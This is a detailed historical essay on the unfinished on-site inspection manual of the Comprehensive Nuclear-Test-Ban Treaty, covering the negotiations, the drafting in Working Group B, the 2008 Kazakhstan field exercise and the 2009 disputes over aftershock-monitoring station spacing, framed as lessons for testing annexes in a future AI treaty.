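# The unfinished inspection manual of the nuclear test ban treaty and its lessons for AI testing annexes

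## 1994–1996: what the treaty settled and what it left to a manual

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, military or civilian. The ban itself takes up two sentences, and much of the remaining text concerns how the parties would detect violations. Monitoring stations around the world record tremors, sounds and radioactivity. When the signals look suspicious, a party can request an on-site inspection, in which an international team searches a limited area to establish whether a nuclear explosion took place there. The negotiators wrote the main rules for these inspections into the treaty and left the detailed procedures to an operational manual, for others to write later.

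Experts and diplomats in Vienna have been drafting the inspection manual since the late 1990s, and in 2026 it is still a draft. Inspection teams have still rehearsed the operation at full scale in Kazakhstan (2008), Jordan (2014) and Namibia (2026), so they can evidently run something close to an inspection without a finished manual. A treaty limiting AI systems would probably need a testing annex setting out how evaluators test models against the treaty's limits, and its negotiators would also be tempted to sign first and write the procedures afterwards.

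The treaty's official text, published by its organisation in Vienna as *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (CTBTO, 2022), lists four elements of verification: an International Monitoring System, consultation and clarification between states, on-site inspections, and confidence-building measures, which concern chemical explosions that others might mistake for nuclear ones. The monitoring system is meant to have 321 stations: 170 seismic stations that detect tremors in the ground, 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles, 60 that detect infrasound (sound too low for human ears) and 11 that detect sound in the oceans. A data centre in Vienna processes the signals, but the states make the final judgement on what an event was.

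A distant station can detect an event and roughly locate it. In August 1995 the scientists running a trial seismic network reported that it could locate an event to within about 1,000 square kilometres, and more precisely in well-covered regions. The treaty also limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometres. Finding out what happened there may require sending people to the site, which is the treaty's strongest means of verification.

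### One inspection, from request to report

A party that detects a tremor it cannot explain on another party's territory may request an inspection. The treaty encourages the two to talk first but does not require it. The party can base its request on data from the monitoring network, its own technical information (from satellites, for example), or both. The request must give the estimated place and time of the event, each with a margin of error, and a map showing the proposed boundaries of the search. It must also include all the data behind the suspicion and the results of any consultation, or the reason there was none.

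A request for an inspection goes to the Executive Council, which has 51 member states, and to the Director-General, who heads the organisation's staff. The Director-General has six hours to pass it to the suspected state and 24 hours to inform all other parties. The suspected state then has 72 hours to offer an explanation. The Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, and an inspection needs at least 30 affirmative votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

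If the Council approves, the team must reach a point of entry within six days after the Council receives the request. If the Council takes its full 96 hours to decide, two days remain to assemble the team and fly it in. No more than 40 members may be in the country at any time, except during drilling. No member may be a national of the requesting or the inspected state.

Part II of the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, which details the inspection rules, lets the inspected state check the team's equipment at the point of entry and exclude any item that lacks approval and certification or falls outside the inspection mandate. The team leader presents the mandate and an initial plan. Officials of the inspected state brief the team on terrain, safety and confidentiality, and may point out places they consider unrelated to the inspection. They must bring the team to the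 inspection area within 36 hours of its arrival, unless the two sides agree on another time. Work there must begin within 72 hours of arrival, which puts the first measurement at most nine days after the request.

The inspection area must be continuous, at most 1,000 square kilometres, and at most 50 kilometres across in any direction. Wherever possible, the team starts with the least intrusive methods and moves on to more intrusive ones only as it needs them. Within 25 days of the inspection's approval, the team sends the Council a progress report. The inspection then continues unless 26 members, a majority of the whole Council, vote within 72 hours to stop it. The team must propose any drilling, and 26 members must vote in favour. The inspection ends 60 days after approval, but the same majority can extend it by up to 70 days. If the team recommends stopping early, the inspection ends unless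 34 members, two-thirds of the Council, object.

The inspection report describes what the team did, what facts it found, how far the inspected state cooperated and how much access it gave. Inspectors who disagree may attach their own observations. The inspected state sees the draft and has 48 hours to comment. The Director-General incorporates the state's proposed changes wherever possible and annexes its comments. The Council then considers whether anyone broke the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for an inspection. It can make a state that made a frivolous request pay for the preparations, or suspend that state's right to make further requests.

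The search area may contain a weapons laboratory or an air base, so the treaty provides for managed access, a set of rules that lets the inspected state protect secrets while inspectors do their work. Article IV gives that state both a right and a duty to make every reasonable effort to show its compliance. It must give inspectors access within the area to establish relevant facts, and it must not impede their movements. It may also take the measures "it deems necessary" to protect national security and unrelated confidential information. It may not use that right to hide a violation, and if it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance by other means.

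The word "deems" lets the inspected state judge, at least in the first instance, what its own security requires. The rules on photographs also favor the state, which may examine every picture, keep those that show sensitive sites unrelated to the inspection, and supply its own camera operator. The team has the right to determine how the inspection proceeds, but it must take into account the steps the state has taken under managed access. Although Part II of the Protocol has eleven paragraphs on restrictions of access, much still depends on what a team leader and a local official would each consider reasonable on site, under time pressure.

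### What the negotiators fought over

The talks opened in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing negotiating forum in Geneva. Delegations worked from a rolling text, a draft that collected all their proposals and that they revised from session to session. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group that followed the talks, reported in *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995) that by the end of the first year the text held more than a thousand pairs of square brackets, which mark wording that delegations have not agreed. Most reflected differences of emphasis, drafting alternatives or punctuation, but the far fewer political differences were much harder to resolve.

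The main dispute over inspections was between speed and protection from abuse. A group of experts reported in December 1994 that two signs of an underground explosion, aftershocks and escaping radioactive gases such as xenon, would have to be observed within a month, and preferably within the first weeks, before they vanished. Someone could also erase or conceal roads and debris. Other traces, such as an underground cavity or residual radioactivity, last longer, but verifying some of them requires drilling.

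The United States concluded that inspectors had to get in fast. In February 1995 it proposed a short, unintrusive first phase of inspection that would start at a state's request unless the Executive Council voted to prevent it. Delegates called this a red-light procedure. A longer, more intrusive second phase would need a positive vote, or a green light. China also backed two phases, but it agreed with India, Israel and Pakistan that inspections should be a last resort, after mandatory and stringent consultation had failed. Russia likewise wanted states to exhaust every other means of clarification first.

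In September 1995 Pakistan's ambassador suggested that others had exaggerated the value of time-critical evidence, which he called "extremely low" for a well-camouflaged test. He may have been right about camouflage, but his technical claim also supported a position Pakistan held for other reasons. Its government spoke of a "historical experience of undue harassment" and did not want hasty inspections. In later disputes about aftershocks or sampling gases such as xenon, a delegation could likewise make a technical argument when its real concern was inspectors' access.

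The second dispute was over what evidence a state could use to request an inspection. China and Pakistan wanted to allow only data from the international network, because few states own spy satellites and those that do could use them selectively. The United States called the question a "treaty breaker". According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), the American military and intelligence agencies had indicated that they would refuse to certify the treaty to the Senate as verifiable unless it clearly allowed them to use their own sources. France proposed a compromise, with a red light for requests based on network data and a green light for those based on national data. The chair of the negotiations, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, eventually wrote a text that allows any relevant technical information the state obtained in accordance with international law.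 The Russians understood this condition to exclude espionage.

After giving way on evidence, China focused on the voting rule. Ramaker's draft of 28 May 1996 required a simple majority of the Council to approve an inspection. The Americans thought this too strict but were willing to accept it. The Chinese ambassador, Sha Zukang, replied that launching an inspection was a matter of substance and so, by the treaty's own logic, required a two-thirds majority. Ramaker kept the simple majority in his text of 28 June and declared the negotiations over, but the United States and China bargained bilaterally in the first weeks of August. Sha made it clear that China could not sign without a change, and the Americans accepted a threshold of 30 of the Council's 51 votes, halfway between a simple majority of 26 and a two-thirds majority of 34. Ramaker presented the change as one of several procedural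 modifications, though according to the Acronym Institute it was the only substantive amendment to his June text.

Two nuclear powers put the whole treaty at risk over four votes, which shows how closely governments read the inspection rules when they thought the wording mattered. The final treaty settled who may request an inspection and on what evidence, who decides and by how many votes, how large the area and the team may be, and when each step must happen. The demand for mandatory consultation was reduced to advice that states should consult "whenever possible", and they kept the right to request an inspection regardless.

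The negotiators gave much less attention to how a team would work on the ground. In October 1995 the composition of teams, managed access, and the rights and responsibilities of both sides were all still open. The Acronym Institute recorded an expectation that such details would "fall into place" once the major political differences were resolved. This proved partly correct. The final text limits team size, lists rights and sets rules for managed access, but paragraph 13 of Part II leaves the procedures for carrying out inspections to the operational manual. Other clauses do the same for the training of inspectors and the specifications for using equipment. The Acronym Institute noted in 1997 that the overflight and managed-access provisions did not cover all of the Russian and Israeli concerns, so both governments had good reason to take an interest in the manual.

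A reasonable argument for using a manual is that instruments improve and a treaty is slow to change. Amending Part II of the Protocol, which covers inspections, takes a special conference at which a majority of all parties votes in favour and none votes against. The treaty's simplified procedure for technical and administrative changes covers the parts of the Protocol on monitoring and confidence-building, but not Part II. The manual is not an integral part of the treaty, so once the treaty is in force, the organisation's staff can revise the manual with the Executive Council's approval. An engineer would welcome this flexibility, but a government worried about intrusive inspections could see it as a way for others to later loosen, without its consent, the terms it negotiated in 1996.

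### The task list of November 1996

On 19 November 1996 the states that had signed the treaty met in New York and set up a Preparatory Commission, which includes all signatories and prepares the verification system until the treaty enters into force. Paragraph 15 of its founding document, CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996), requires the Commission to develop an operational manual with "all appropriate legal, technical and administrative procedures" and a list of equipment for use during inspections. The Commission must also set up a training programme for inspectors, and acquire and test equipment.

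An appendix lists what the manual would probably have to contain. The list has nineteen entries, and its authors called it indicative, so the drafters could add to it. One way to sort the entries is to ask whether a change of wording could alter what inspectors get to see, or what the inspected state may keep from them. For nine of them the answer is mostly no:

- forms for nominating and designating inspectors
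- inspectors' training and qualification
- points of entry
- the use of chartered aircraft
- formats for requests, mandates and notifications
- reimbursement of the inspected state's costs
- certification of laboratories
- inspections in areas that belong to no state
- formats for the findings and the final report

These can still take a long time to write, but a delegation that loses an argument about the format of a notification gives up little.

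The other ten look technical at first sight, and each has a political side:

| Task in the appendix | Technical side | Political side |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment list and specifications | Which instruments can find traces of an explosion | What else those instruments could record near a military site |
| Equipment checks on arrival | Seals, certificates, storage | How easily a state can turn an instrument away |
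| Safety, health and confidentiality | Protecting the team from hazards | Whether a safety rule can serve to keep inspectors out |
| Rights of the inspected state | Procedures for comments and copies | How far the state can steer the plan or withhold photographs |
| Team communications | Approved and certified devices | Whether the team depends on the inspected state's lines |
| Observers | Nominations and notifications | How much the requesting state's representative gets to see |
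| Inspection activities and techniques | Survey methods and their order | When the team may move to more intrusive methods |
| Overflights | Use of instruments in the air | What the team may record from above |
| Samples | Scientific criteria for collection and analysis | Where samples go and who may analyse them |
| Data and samples after the inspection | Storage and handling | Who keeps information about the state's territory |

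The list of tasks for the manual's drafters has no separate entry for managed access, which the Protocol covers in paragraphs 86 to 96. The list follows the Protocol's order fairly closely and cites its paragraphs, but it goes from overflights (paragraphs 71 to 85) straight to samples (from paragraph 97). The entries on confidentiality and the inspected state's rights touch on managed access, so the drafters did have some instruction to deal with it. Russia and Israel had left the negotiations with open concerns about managed access, but the negotiators may have overlooked it when they wrote the list, or they may have thought the Protocol's eleven paragraphs were sufficient.

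Monitoring got a better start than inspections. The resolution required the Commission to establish, at its second plenary session, an initial plan for the stations and the data centre, and to take over technical tests that the Conference on Disarmament's group of scientific experts had already begun. The scientists who ran those tests had written operational manuals for them and expected the manuals to be useful later. The resolution named no such tests for inspections. Its only deadline for the inspection manual was the first session of the Conference of the States Parties, the assembly of all states that have joined the treaty, which cannot meet until the treaty enters into force.

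### Who agrees the text and who adopts it

The manual is drafted in Working Group B, the Commission's working group on verification, which is open to all signatories. According to *Navigating the CTBTO*, a guide by Mayhew and Höfter from a Vienna research centre, the group usually meets twice a year for about ten days, and most of those who attend are technical experts who live outside Vienna. They also have to cover the monitoring stations and the data centre in that time. The Provisional Technical Secretariat, the Commission's international staff in Vienna, prepares material and works on the manual under the group's direction. Working Group B makes recommendations to the full Commission.

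Under the 1996 resolution, the Commission should take all decisions by consensus. If an issue comes up for a vote, the chairman defers the vote for 24 hours, tries to bring about consensus in that time, and reports to the Commission. If there is still no consensus, questions of procedure need a simple majority of the members present and voting, and questions of substance need a two-thirds majority. When members dispute whether a question is procedural, it counts as substantive unless the Commission decides otherwise by a two-thirds majority. Under these rules, no single state can block the manual in the Commission, although Mayhew and Höfter write that in practice all of its organs aim for consensus.

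The Commission can approve only a draft. Only the Conference of the States Parties can adopt it as the manual that inspectors would use, and it does so at its first session, which must open within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force. The Conference has nearly the same decision rule as the Commission, including the 24-hour pause and the two-thirds majority for matters of substance. Its membership is different, so a state that has signed but not ratified takes part in drafting the manual but would have no vote on adopting it.

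The treaty enters into force, or becomes binding, 180 days after all 44 states it lists by name have ratified it. These are the members of the Conference on Disarmament that took part in its 1996 session and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of countries with nuclear power or research reactors. Any one of them can hold up the treaty indefinitely, and nine ratifications were still missing in November 2024.

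The statement that the manual "is still a draft" can mean that it has not been agreed or that it has not been adopted. The manual is agreed when the drafters have settled all disputed wording and the Commission has approved the text. It is adopted when the Conference has approved it after the treaty enters into force. Even if the delegations had settled the last disputed wording in 2005, the manual would still be a draft in 2026, because the Conference has never met. The missing ratifications fully explain why the manual has not been adopted, but they don't explain in the same way why it has not been agreed, since nothing in the treaty or the resolution prevents signatories from agreeing on every word in advance.

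Article IV requires the verification system, including inspections, to be capable of doing its job when the treaty enters into force. If the last of the 44 required states ratified while the inspection manual still contained bracketed text, the drafters would have 180 days before the treaty took effect, and at most 30 more before the Conference met, to resolve what they had left unsettled since the 1990s.

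## 1997–2008: from first drafts to a 252-page model text

Working Group B began work on inspections in April 1997, at a two-week session in Vienna that drew experts from more than 40 states. Ten task leaders ran the discussions, each an expert who chaired the drafting of one subject and proposed text for it. According to the CTBTO Preparatory Commission's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997), the task leaders drafted papers in advance, other experts contributed from home, and the results were revised at informal meetings in Vienna. A task leader cannot settle a dispute but has some influence over it, because the other experts mostly react to the task leader's text.

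The inspection experts divided their subject into 27 topics and gave high priority to six: inspection techniques, overflights, samples, equipment, confidentiality and the rights of the inspected state. They also labelled the topics as technical, legal, administrative, logistical or political. They classed overflights and samples as mainly technical, and subjects such as points of entry and inspection areas that cross a border as political. These labels seem reversed, because a government with a missile base in the search area will care more about what a helicopter crew can record than about which airport the inspectors fly into.

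The entry on the inspected state's rights cites three of the Protocol's eleven paragraphs on managed access. In a footnote, the experts made the entry's high priority conditional on a state presenting detailed proposals. The 1996 task list had no separate entry for managed access.

In a history of its secretariat's first 15 years, the CTBTO Preparatory Commission (2013) admits that inspections lagged behind monitoring from the start. The secretariat's inspection division opened on 14 July 1997 and had six of the secretariat's about 90 staff at the end of that year. The Commission wanted the monitoring stations and the data centre first. These could also run provisionally before the treaty took effect, whereas real inspections could not.

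The work was nevertheless somewhat urgent, because people in Vienna still assumed that the treaty would enter into force soon. They also knew that some governments might look at the inspection procedures before deciding whether to ratify, so an unfinished manual could delay the ratifications that would have forced the drafters to finish it.

### The drafts of 1998 to 2000

The secretariat issued the first rolling text on 11 August 1998. The UN's *On-site inspection operational manual* (1998) runs to 68 pages and covers only chapter 6. In the outline used then, chapter 5 dealt with inspection requests and chapter 8 with reports, so chapter 6 probably covered much of the work in the field. The UN's digital library lists these early papers as UN publications, but their reference numbers show that they came from the secretariat or from task leaders.

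Three weeks later, on 1 September, a task leader circulated the UN's 36-page *Draft concept of operations for a comprehensive nuclear-test-ban Treaty on-site inspection* (1998). A concept of operations describes how an inspection would run from beginning to end. Drafters in Vienna worked on it alongside the detailed rules instead of agreeing on it first. By 14 April 1999, the UN's *Compilation of work on the draft concept of operations* (1999) had reached 105 pages.

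Chapter 6 grew as well. The UN's *Drafting elements of on-site inspection operational manual* (1999), dated 12 August, has 109 pages and contains an initial rolling text of two of the chapter's sections, A and D. A year earlier, the whole chapter was 68 pages long. Page counts are a crude measure, since layouts and annexes differ and a longer draft may be more complete, but the drafters were clearly not converging on a short text. The draft manual for seismic stations grew much more slowly, from 37 pages in the UN's *Operational manual for seismological monitoring and the international exchange of seismological data* (1998) to 52 pages in the CTBTO Preparatory Commission's version of September 2004.

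The contributions from the spring of 2000 are much smaller. The UN's *Contribution to the OSI Operational Manual* (2000), dated 18 April, explains in three pages how to handle an inspection request. A second UN paper of the same day covers the 25-day progress report in two pages, and a third gives a ten-page format for the inspection plan. On 4 May the UN's *Contributions to the OSI operational manual* (2000) added 23 pages of forms. These papers were useful, but they covered the parts of the manual where delegations had least to lose. The secretariat could write them without deciding, for example, how close an inspector may come to an aircraft hangar.

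### How a rolling text grows

A rolling text lets every delegation see its own proposal in the draft. Suppose one delegation wants the inspection team to be allowed to take air samples at any time. A second wants the inspected state to consent first, and a third would allow sampling only in daylight. The draft would then read, in invented but typical wording: "The team [may] [may, with the consent of the inspected state,] take air samples [at any time] [in daylight]."

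That sentence has four possible readings. A delegation that wants no such rule can put another pair of brackets around the whole sentence, which makes five possible outcomes. Ten such sentences, if they were independent, would allow nearly ten million versions of a page. In practice delegations trade one bracket for another, so the real number of choices is far smaller. But an instructor could not train inspectors from such a page, because it leaves open whether they need consent.

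The method has advantages. Nobody loses an argument just by missing a meeting, a diplomat can show the ministry at home that its position is still in the text, and the chair can see exactly where the disagreements are.

Adding words to the draft is much easier than removing them. Any delegation can propose alternative wording, but under the consensus practice that Mayhew and Höfter describe, that wording can be deleted only if the delegation gives way. A delegate who is unsure of the government's position will usually keep the brackets, since giving up wording is harder to explain at home than leaving it for the next session. Sessions take place only about every six months, so a single sentence can easily remain unresolved for years. More participants can also propose more alternatives, and by February 2007 Working Group B was drawing representatives from 84 states, about twice as many as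 in April 1997.

### The American absence

The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, but American experts did not leave the inspection work at once. That same month they joined experts from China, France, Israel, Kazakhstan, Russia, Britain and the secretariat in a field experiment at the former Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The twelve-member team had to investigate an underground explosion of 100 tonnes of conventional explosive without knowing where it had taken place. A year earlier, American and Russian specialists had rehearsed an inspection around a table in the Russian town of Snezhinsk.

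The United States stopped supporting inspection work under President George W. Bush. In January 2001 his secretary of state, Colin Powell, said that Bush would not ask the Senate to reconsider the treaty. *Helms Urges Bush to Reject CTBT, US Details Plans to Fund CTBTO* (2001), in Disarmament Diplomacy, reported that in March Jesse Helms, the chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, urged the administration to withdraw the American signature and stop all funding. Instead, on 21 August 2001, Pierce Corden, an American representative to the Commission, announced in Vienna that the United States would keep paying for the monitoring network but would neither fund nor take part in inspection work.

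The statement surprised other delegations, and some asked Washington to reconsider, according to Bleek's *White House to Partially Fund Test Ban Implementing Body*. Russia's foreign ministry suggested that the step broke the obligations of a signatory. The Arms Control Association's *Bush Requests Funds for CTBT Monitoring* explains that the administration valued the monitoring data for its own sake but had no use for inspections because it did not want the treaty to enter into force. *CTBT Rogue State?* (Kimball 2001) describes the announcement as one of a series of harder-line steps that autumn, including an American boycott of the November conference on bringing the treaty into force.

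The end of the absence is harder to date than its beginning. A leaked US cable on the CTBTO's August 2009 session shows that an American delegation was back by then and proposing changes to most of the inspection papers under discussion. The session also discussed the *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-16*, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, had prepared, so American experts had probably returned some months earlier. The most likely explanation is that Barack Obama, who supported the treaty, became president in January 2009. If so, the absence lasted between seven and eight years.

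The sums were small. An internal State Department analysis put everything outside monitoring at almost 4.5 percent of the Commission's budget, or about $900,000 of the $20 million that the United States owed for 2002. But the inspection budget was also small, and the United States paid nearly a quarter of the Commission's costs, so inspection work lost roughly a quarter of its money unless other states made up the difference.

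The Washington Times (2007) reported in May of that year that the United States had lost its vote in the Commission because it owed $38 million, a debt going back to 2002. The $900,000 a year it withheld from inspections would explain only about $5 million of that. The lost vote probably mattered little to the manual, since the drafters worked by consensus and the Americans were not taking part.

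The technical work continued without them. In 2002 the secretariat ran a larger experiment in Kazakhstan, where more than 25 people from 17 states and the secretariat acted as inspectors. It began with the detonation of 12.5 tonnes of explosive about 200 metres underground, followed by several much smaller charges that imitated aftershocks. The inspectors set up portable seismometers, took soil and air samples and searched from a helicopter. One of their several hundred lessons was that studying the faint aftershocks of a small explosion requires different instruments, software and training from those used for natural earthquakes. This led to further work on a special system for recording aftershocks.

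In November of the same year the secretariat tried out a course for future team leaders, with simulated negotiations between inspectors and an inspected state. The CTBTO lists participants from twelve states, including Russia, China and France but not the United States. The course was also meant to produce suggestions for the manual.

The United States had carried out more nuclear tests than any other country, so the drafters lost people who knew what an underground explosion leaves behind. They also lost a delegation that, in the 1995 negotiations, had wanted inspectors to have a free hand. The American absence cannot explain the shift to short papers, which came in the spring of 2000, more than a year before Corden's statement. The Senate vote is a more plausible cause, because it made entry into force look remote, and according to the Commission's history, inspection work depended on that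 prospect more than monitoring did. But the closeness of the two dates is weak evidence that one event caused the other, and the secretariat may have turned to the forms simply because someone had to write them.

### From rolling text to model text

In late 2002 the secretariat was still calling the manual an "Initial Draft Rolling Text", and an "Interim Draft Rolling Text" followed. Malcolm Coxhead, an official of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, took over the drafting as task leader in mid-2004.

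Coxhead had to compete for the experts' attention. The CTBTO's *Working Group on verification issues (Working Group B) concludes it's twenty-eighth session*, a summary for the public, lists the main subjects of a two-week meeting in February 2007, including a ten-year communications contract, the response to North Korea's nuclear test of October 2006, tsunami warnings and preparations for an inspection exercise in Kazakhstan. It does not mention the manual, but the list is not exhaustive, so the experts may well have discussed it.

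The CTBTO Preparatory Commission's *Model text for the draft OSI Operational Manual* (2008), a new draft dated 26 February, followed a year later. It has 252 pages and appeared only in English. A model text is a consolidated draft in which the task leader replaces the competing proposals with wording that might be acceptable to all. This one covered the whole inspection, from general provisions to the team's departure, but was only a little more than twice as long as the 1999 paper on two sections of one chapter. Coxhead also rearranged the material, and reports, which had been in chapter 8 in 2000, were now in chapter 11.

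A clean text helps a task leader in ways that a rolling text cannot. People can read it from start to finish and notice where two chapters contradict each other, and the secretariat can test the procedures it describes in the field. Above all, a delegation that dislikes a paragraph has to object and offer something better, instead of just leaving its brackets in place.

Jaap Ramaker had used the same method on the treaty itself in 1996, but he had a deadline that summer. Coxhead had no fixed deadline because nobody knew when the treaty's parties would first meet, so a delegation that disliked his wording could wait.

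The main risk is that governments stop regarding the text as their own. Someone has to decide which proposals to merge or drop, and a delegation that finds its wording gone may suspect that the task leader has used editing to settle a political question. Iran later submitted a paper on issues that it said had been lost between the interim rolling text and the model text. It asked Coxhead to restore them, in brackets or in a note, so that its diplomats would have something to report to their capital.

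By August 2009 delegations were working from a later version of the clean text and adding new brackets to it. A model text is still a better starting point for inspectors than a rolling text, but it doesn't remove the disagreement that produced the brackets, and at best it makes delegations argue about one sentence at a time.

### Kazakhstan, 2008

The secretariat held its first Integrated Field Exercise, a full-scale simulated inspection, in Kazakhstan in August and September 2008, when the model text was six months old. Preparations had taken about three years and involved eleven task forces with more than 50 experts. Smaller exercises came first, including one in June 2007 in which a team practised measuring radiation on the ground and from the air in the evacuated zone around Chernobyl.

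Almost 200 people took part in the 2008 exercise, including support staff from Kazakhstan. The organisers flew in 50 tonnes of equipment and set up a base 150 kilometres from the nearest town. The inspection area and the team were as large as the treaty allows, and the exercise used nearly the full range of techniques. Some participants played inspectors and others played officials of the inspected state, while 14 observers watched. The exercise had an initial and a continuation period, like a real inspection, but the organisers compressed the schedule.

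Coxhead and Jepsen (2009), in *Putting the CTBT into practice*, say such a search should narrow in stages. Inspectors first look for cracks, equipment and disturbed ground, survey radiation, and place seismometers to catch aftershocks. These steps should reduce the area to patches of a few square kilometres or less. Ground-penetrating radar and magnetic field mapping work badly over large areas, so it makes sense to use them only after that. In Kazakhstan the team spent 353 hours on inspection activities, covered more than 4,700 kilometres on the ground and flew more than 2,500.

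The evaluation was fairly careful. Outside experts in the various techniques observed the exercise, participants filled in surveys and gave interviews, and the evaluators checked whether information from different sources agreed. The secretariat then sorted through almost 900 observations. In its own history, it calls the exercise successful and a major step towards readiness, though an organisation can be expected to write favourably about its largest exercise so far. The figures do show that it could move people and equipment to a remote site, keep them working there for weeks and bring them home.

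The workshop that considered the results was blunter. The *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-16* concluded that many elements still needed development and that the organisation could not develop them all at once. Its technical priorities included visual observation, infrared imaging, and the sampling and analysis of radioactive particles and gases. The last was a serious gap because cracks and aftershocks can suggest an explosion, but radioactive material of the right kind is the clearest evidence that it was nuclear. The workshop also asked for better health and safety arrangements, communications and data handling. It found that the secretariat's inspection division lacked the expertise to develop key parts of the system.

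Some problems concerned the procedures themselves, unlike the shortage of specialists, which no manual could have fixed. The people playing the inspected state did not know some of its main duties under the treaty. The team needed clearer rules for identifying and marking the inspection area's boundaries. At the end, workers were taking the base apart while the two sides were still going through the report of preliminary findings.

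Better wording could help with all of these, and none of them looks at first like a matter of national security. In 2009 the Commission approved an action plan for equipment, training and techniques. Coxhead turned the lessons about procedure into papers proposing changes to the model text, and in August 2009 he submitted seven papers to Working Group B.

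## August 2009: technical disputes and what lay behind them

Working Group B opened its 33rd session on 17 August 2009, and its inspection experts spent much of the first nine days on Coxhead's seven papers. On 3 September the American mission in Vienna sent Washington a long cable about these CTBTO discussions, which was later leaked. It records the delegations' positions on each subject. But it is one delegation's account, written to report that the delegation had carried out its instructions.

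A few details in the cable call for caution. According to its summary, the session accepted most American proposals, but later paragraphs show that several important ones were left in brackets or postponed. The diplomats also cited the Protocol for the treaty's clause on inspection requests, which is in Article IV. They called a Russian intervention on equipment confused, but the problem may have been language. The US Mission in Vienna's *CTBT* (2009), a cable from May, reports that the Russians had reminded others that many of their experts could not speak English. Argentina's experts were not due until the second week and China's were having trouble getting visas, so both countries began the debates without them.

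The mission also had firm views on Iran, which objects more often than anyone else in its account. In *Moving Forward on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (US Mission in Vienna, February 2009), the diplomats wrote that Iran could pose as a strong supporter of a treaty it had not ratified, and that they could not put that support to the test while the United States itself rejected the treaty. They acknowledged that many developing countries had a grievance, because Washington had pushed for the monitoring network while staying outside the treaty. So the motives that follow are mostly inferences from what each delegation proposed and what it stood to gain.

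### How far apart to put the seismic stations

After an underground nuclear explosion, rock falls into the cavity and the surrounding ground settles, which causes small aftershocks. According to Joswig's *Seismic Aftershock Monitoring system (SAMS) der CTBTO*, these can be as weak as magnitude −2 and may come only once or a few times a day. One that weak releases about 30 million times less energy than the smallest earthquake people can feel. Inspectors need a seismometer within a few kilometres to detect it.

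The draft manual called for neighbouring stations to be 3 to 6 kilometres apart. Coxhead's paper proposed 3 to 5 kilometres. A secretariat representative explained that field tests favoured the shorter spacing and that detection became much worse beyond 6 kilometres.

Some simple geometry shows what is at stake. On a square grid, the number of stations is roughly the area divided by the square of the distance between them. The worst-placed spot is the middle of a square, about 0.71 times that distance from the nearest station. For the largest inspection area the treaty allows, 1,000 square kilometres, this gives:

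| Distance between stations | Stations needed | Worst-placed spot | Days to install at the 2008 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 km | 111 | 2.1 km away | 21 |
| 5 km | 40 | 3.5 km away | 7 |
| 6 km | 28 | 4.2 km away | 5 |

The last column uses the pace Joswig reports from the Kazakhstan exercise, where four teams of two installed 27 stations in five days. Each station was a small array, with a central seismometer and three others about 100 metres away. He estimates that at good times the network could detect magnitude −2 events at 3 to 4 kilometres. A 5-kilometre grid would then put every spot within range of a station, while a 6-kilometre grid would leave gaps. A 3-kilometre grid would be more sensitive, but the same eight people would need three weeks to install it, and many aftershocks might be over by then.

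The secretariat's proposal therefore looks sensible, perhaps even a little generous. Heavy rain and strong wind reduced detection on the first three days in Kazakhstan, and locating an aftershock usually takes more than one station. The exercise used about 30 stations spaced 5 kilometres apart, enough to cover only about 750 of the 1,000 square kilometres. *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-19* (Sweeney, 2011) records that experts later asked for at least 50 stations, citing a table in the model text. Spread over the full area on a square grid, 50 stations would be about 4.5 kilometres apart.

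The change also affects the inspected state, because full coverage would take at least 40 stations instead of 28. Inspectors would have to install instruments in at least 12 more places and return to each to collect data and change batteries. No one in the cable makes this point. But Japan and Iran asked why the secretariat wanted the change, and Japan doubted that it was consistent with another sentence in the paper, which put seismometers within a few kilometres of the source.

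Iran's delegation said that the manual would have to cover eight points about aftershock monitoring that the paper did not adequately address:

- how to establish a network of stations
- how to determine the number of stations
- what the equipment can and cannot do
- when, where and how to deploy it
- how to choose the part of the inspection area to monitor
- how to adapt the technique to different terrain
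- which signals to look for, as a guide to choosing equipment
- how to work out an event's magnitude, with a definition of "expected detection thresholds"

Coxhead replied that the model text already dealt with many of these and asked for a written statement. The Iranians had a draft but were not ready to hand it over, though they thought the group knew enough to respond. Their list could be a way to keep a chapter open, but it is also close to what a new inspector would want to know. Japan, an American ally, also asked for specific guidance on where to put the stations.

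The paper called for each station to record for at least two to three days. Iran also objected that this was too long, because its experts believed the analysis took at least ten days and the aftershocks would fade in the meantime. The secretariat representative answered that the entire analysis had taken four to five days in Kazakhstan.

This difference matters because the progress report is due 25 days after the Council approves an inspection. If everyone uses the full time allowed for the decision, travel and preparation, about 20 days remain for fieldwork before the report. Five days of installation, three of recording and ten of analysis would take 18 of them. With five days of analysis, the total would be 13, leaving a week to visit the places identified from the recordings. Some of these steps can overlap.

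The secretariat's figure came from a single exercise it had run itself. Analysts went through nine days of recordings and picked out 360 events, 15 of them in or possibly in the inspection area. Recordings from a region with more earthquakes or mining would probably take longer to analyze. Still, in the American account, Iran had only an expert opinion to set against the secretariat's measurement.

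The Americans disliked the numbers for a different reason. They worried that the text restricted the inspectors too much, and argued that at some point states had to trust the team's expertise. Their alternative based the distance between stations on terrain, sources of noise and other local conditions, and gave no figure. It also dropped the monitoring period of two to three days: "Each station should monitor as long as the Team Leader directs." Britain and Coxhead agreed that the team needed flexibility. The secretariat representative shared some of the American concern but did not think the text was too detailed. Iran accepted that the team would decide, but wanted guidelines for its decisions and asked for clarification of the sentence about the team leader.

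A fixed distance between stations limits the team leader even if it is well chosen. If one valley looks suspicious and the rest of the area is flat and quiet, the leader may want stations 2 kilometres apart in the valley and 8 kilometres apart elsewhere. When the manual specifies 3 to 5 kilometres, an official of the inspected state can object to both spacings, and the aftershocks may fade while they argue. But without a specified distance, the official has little to cite against a cluster of instruments that the leader wants beside an air base.

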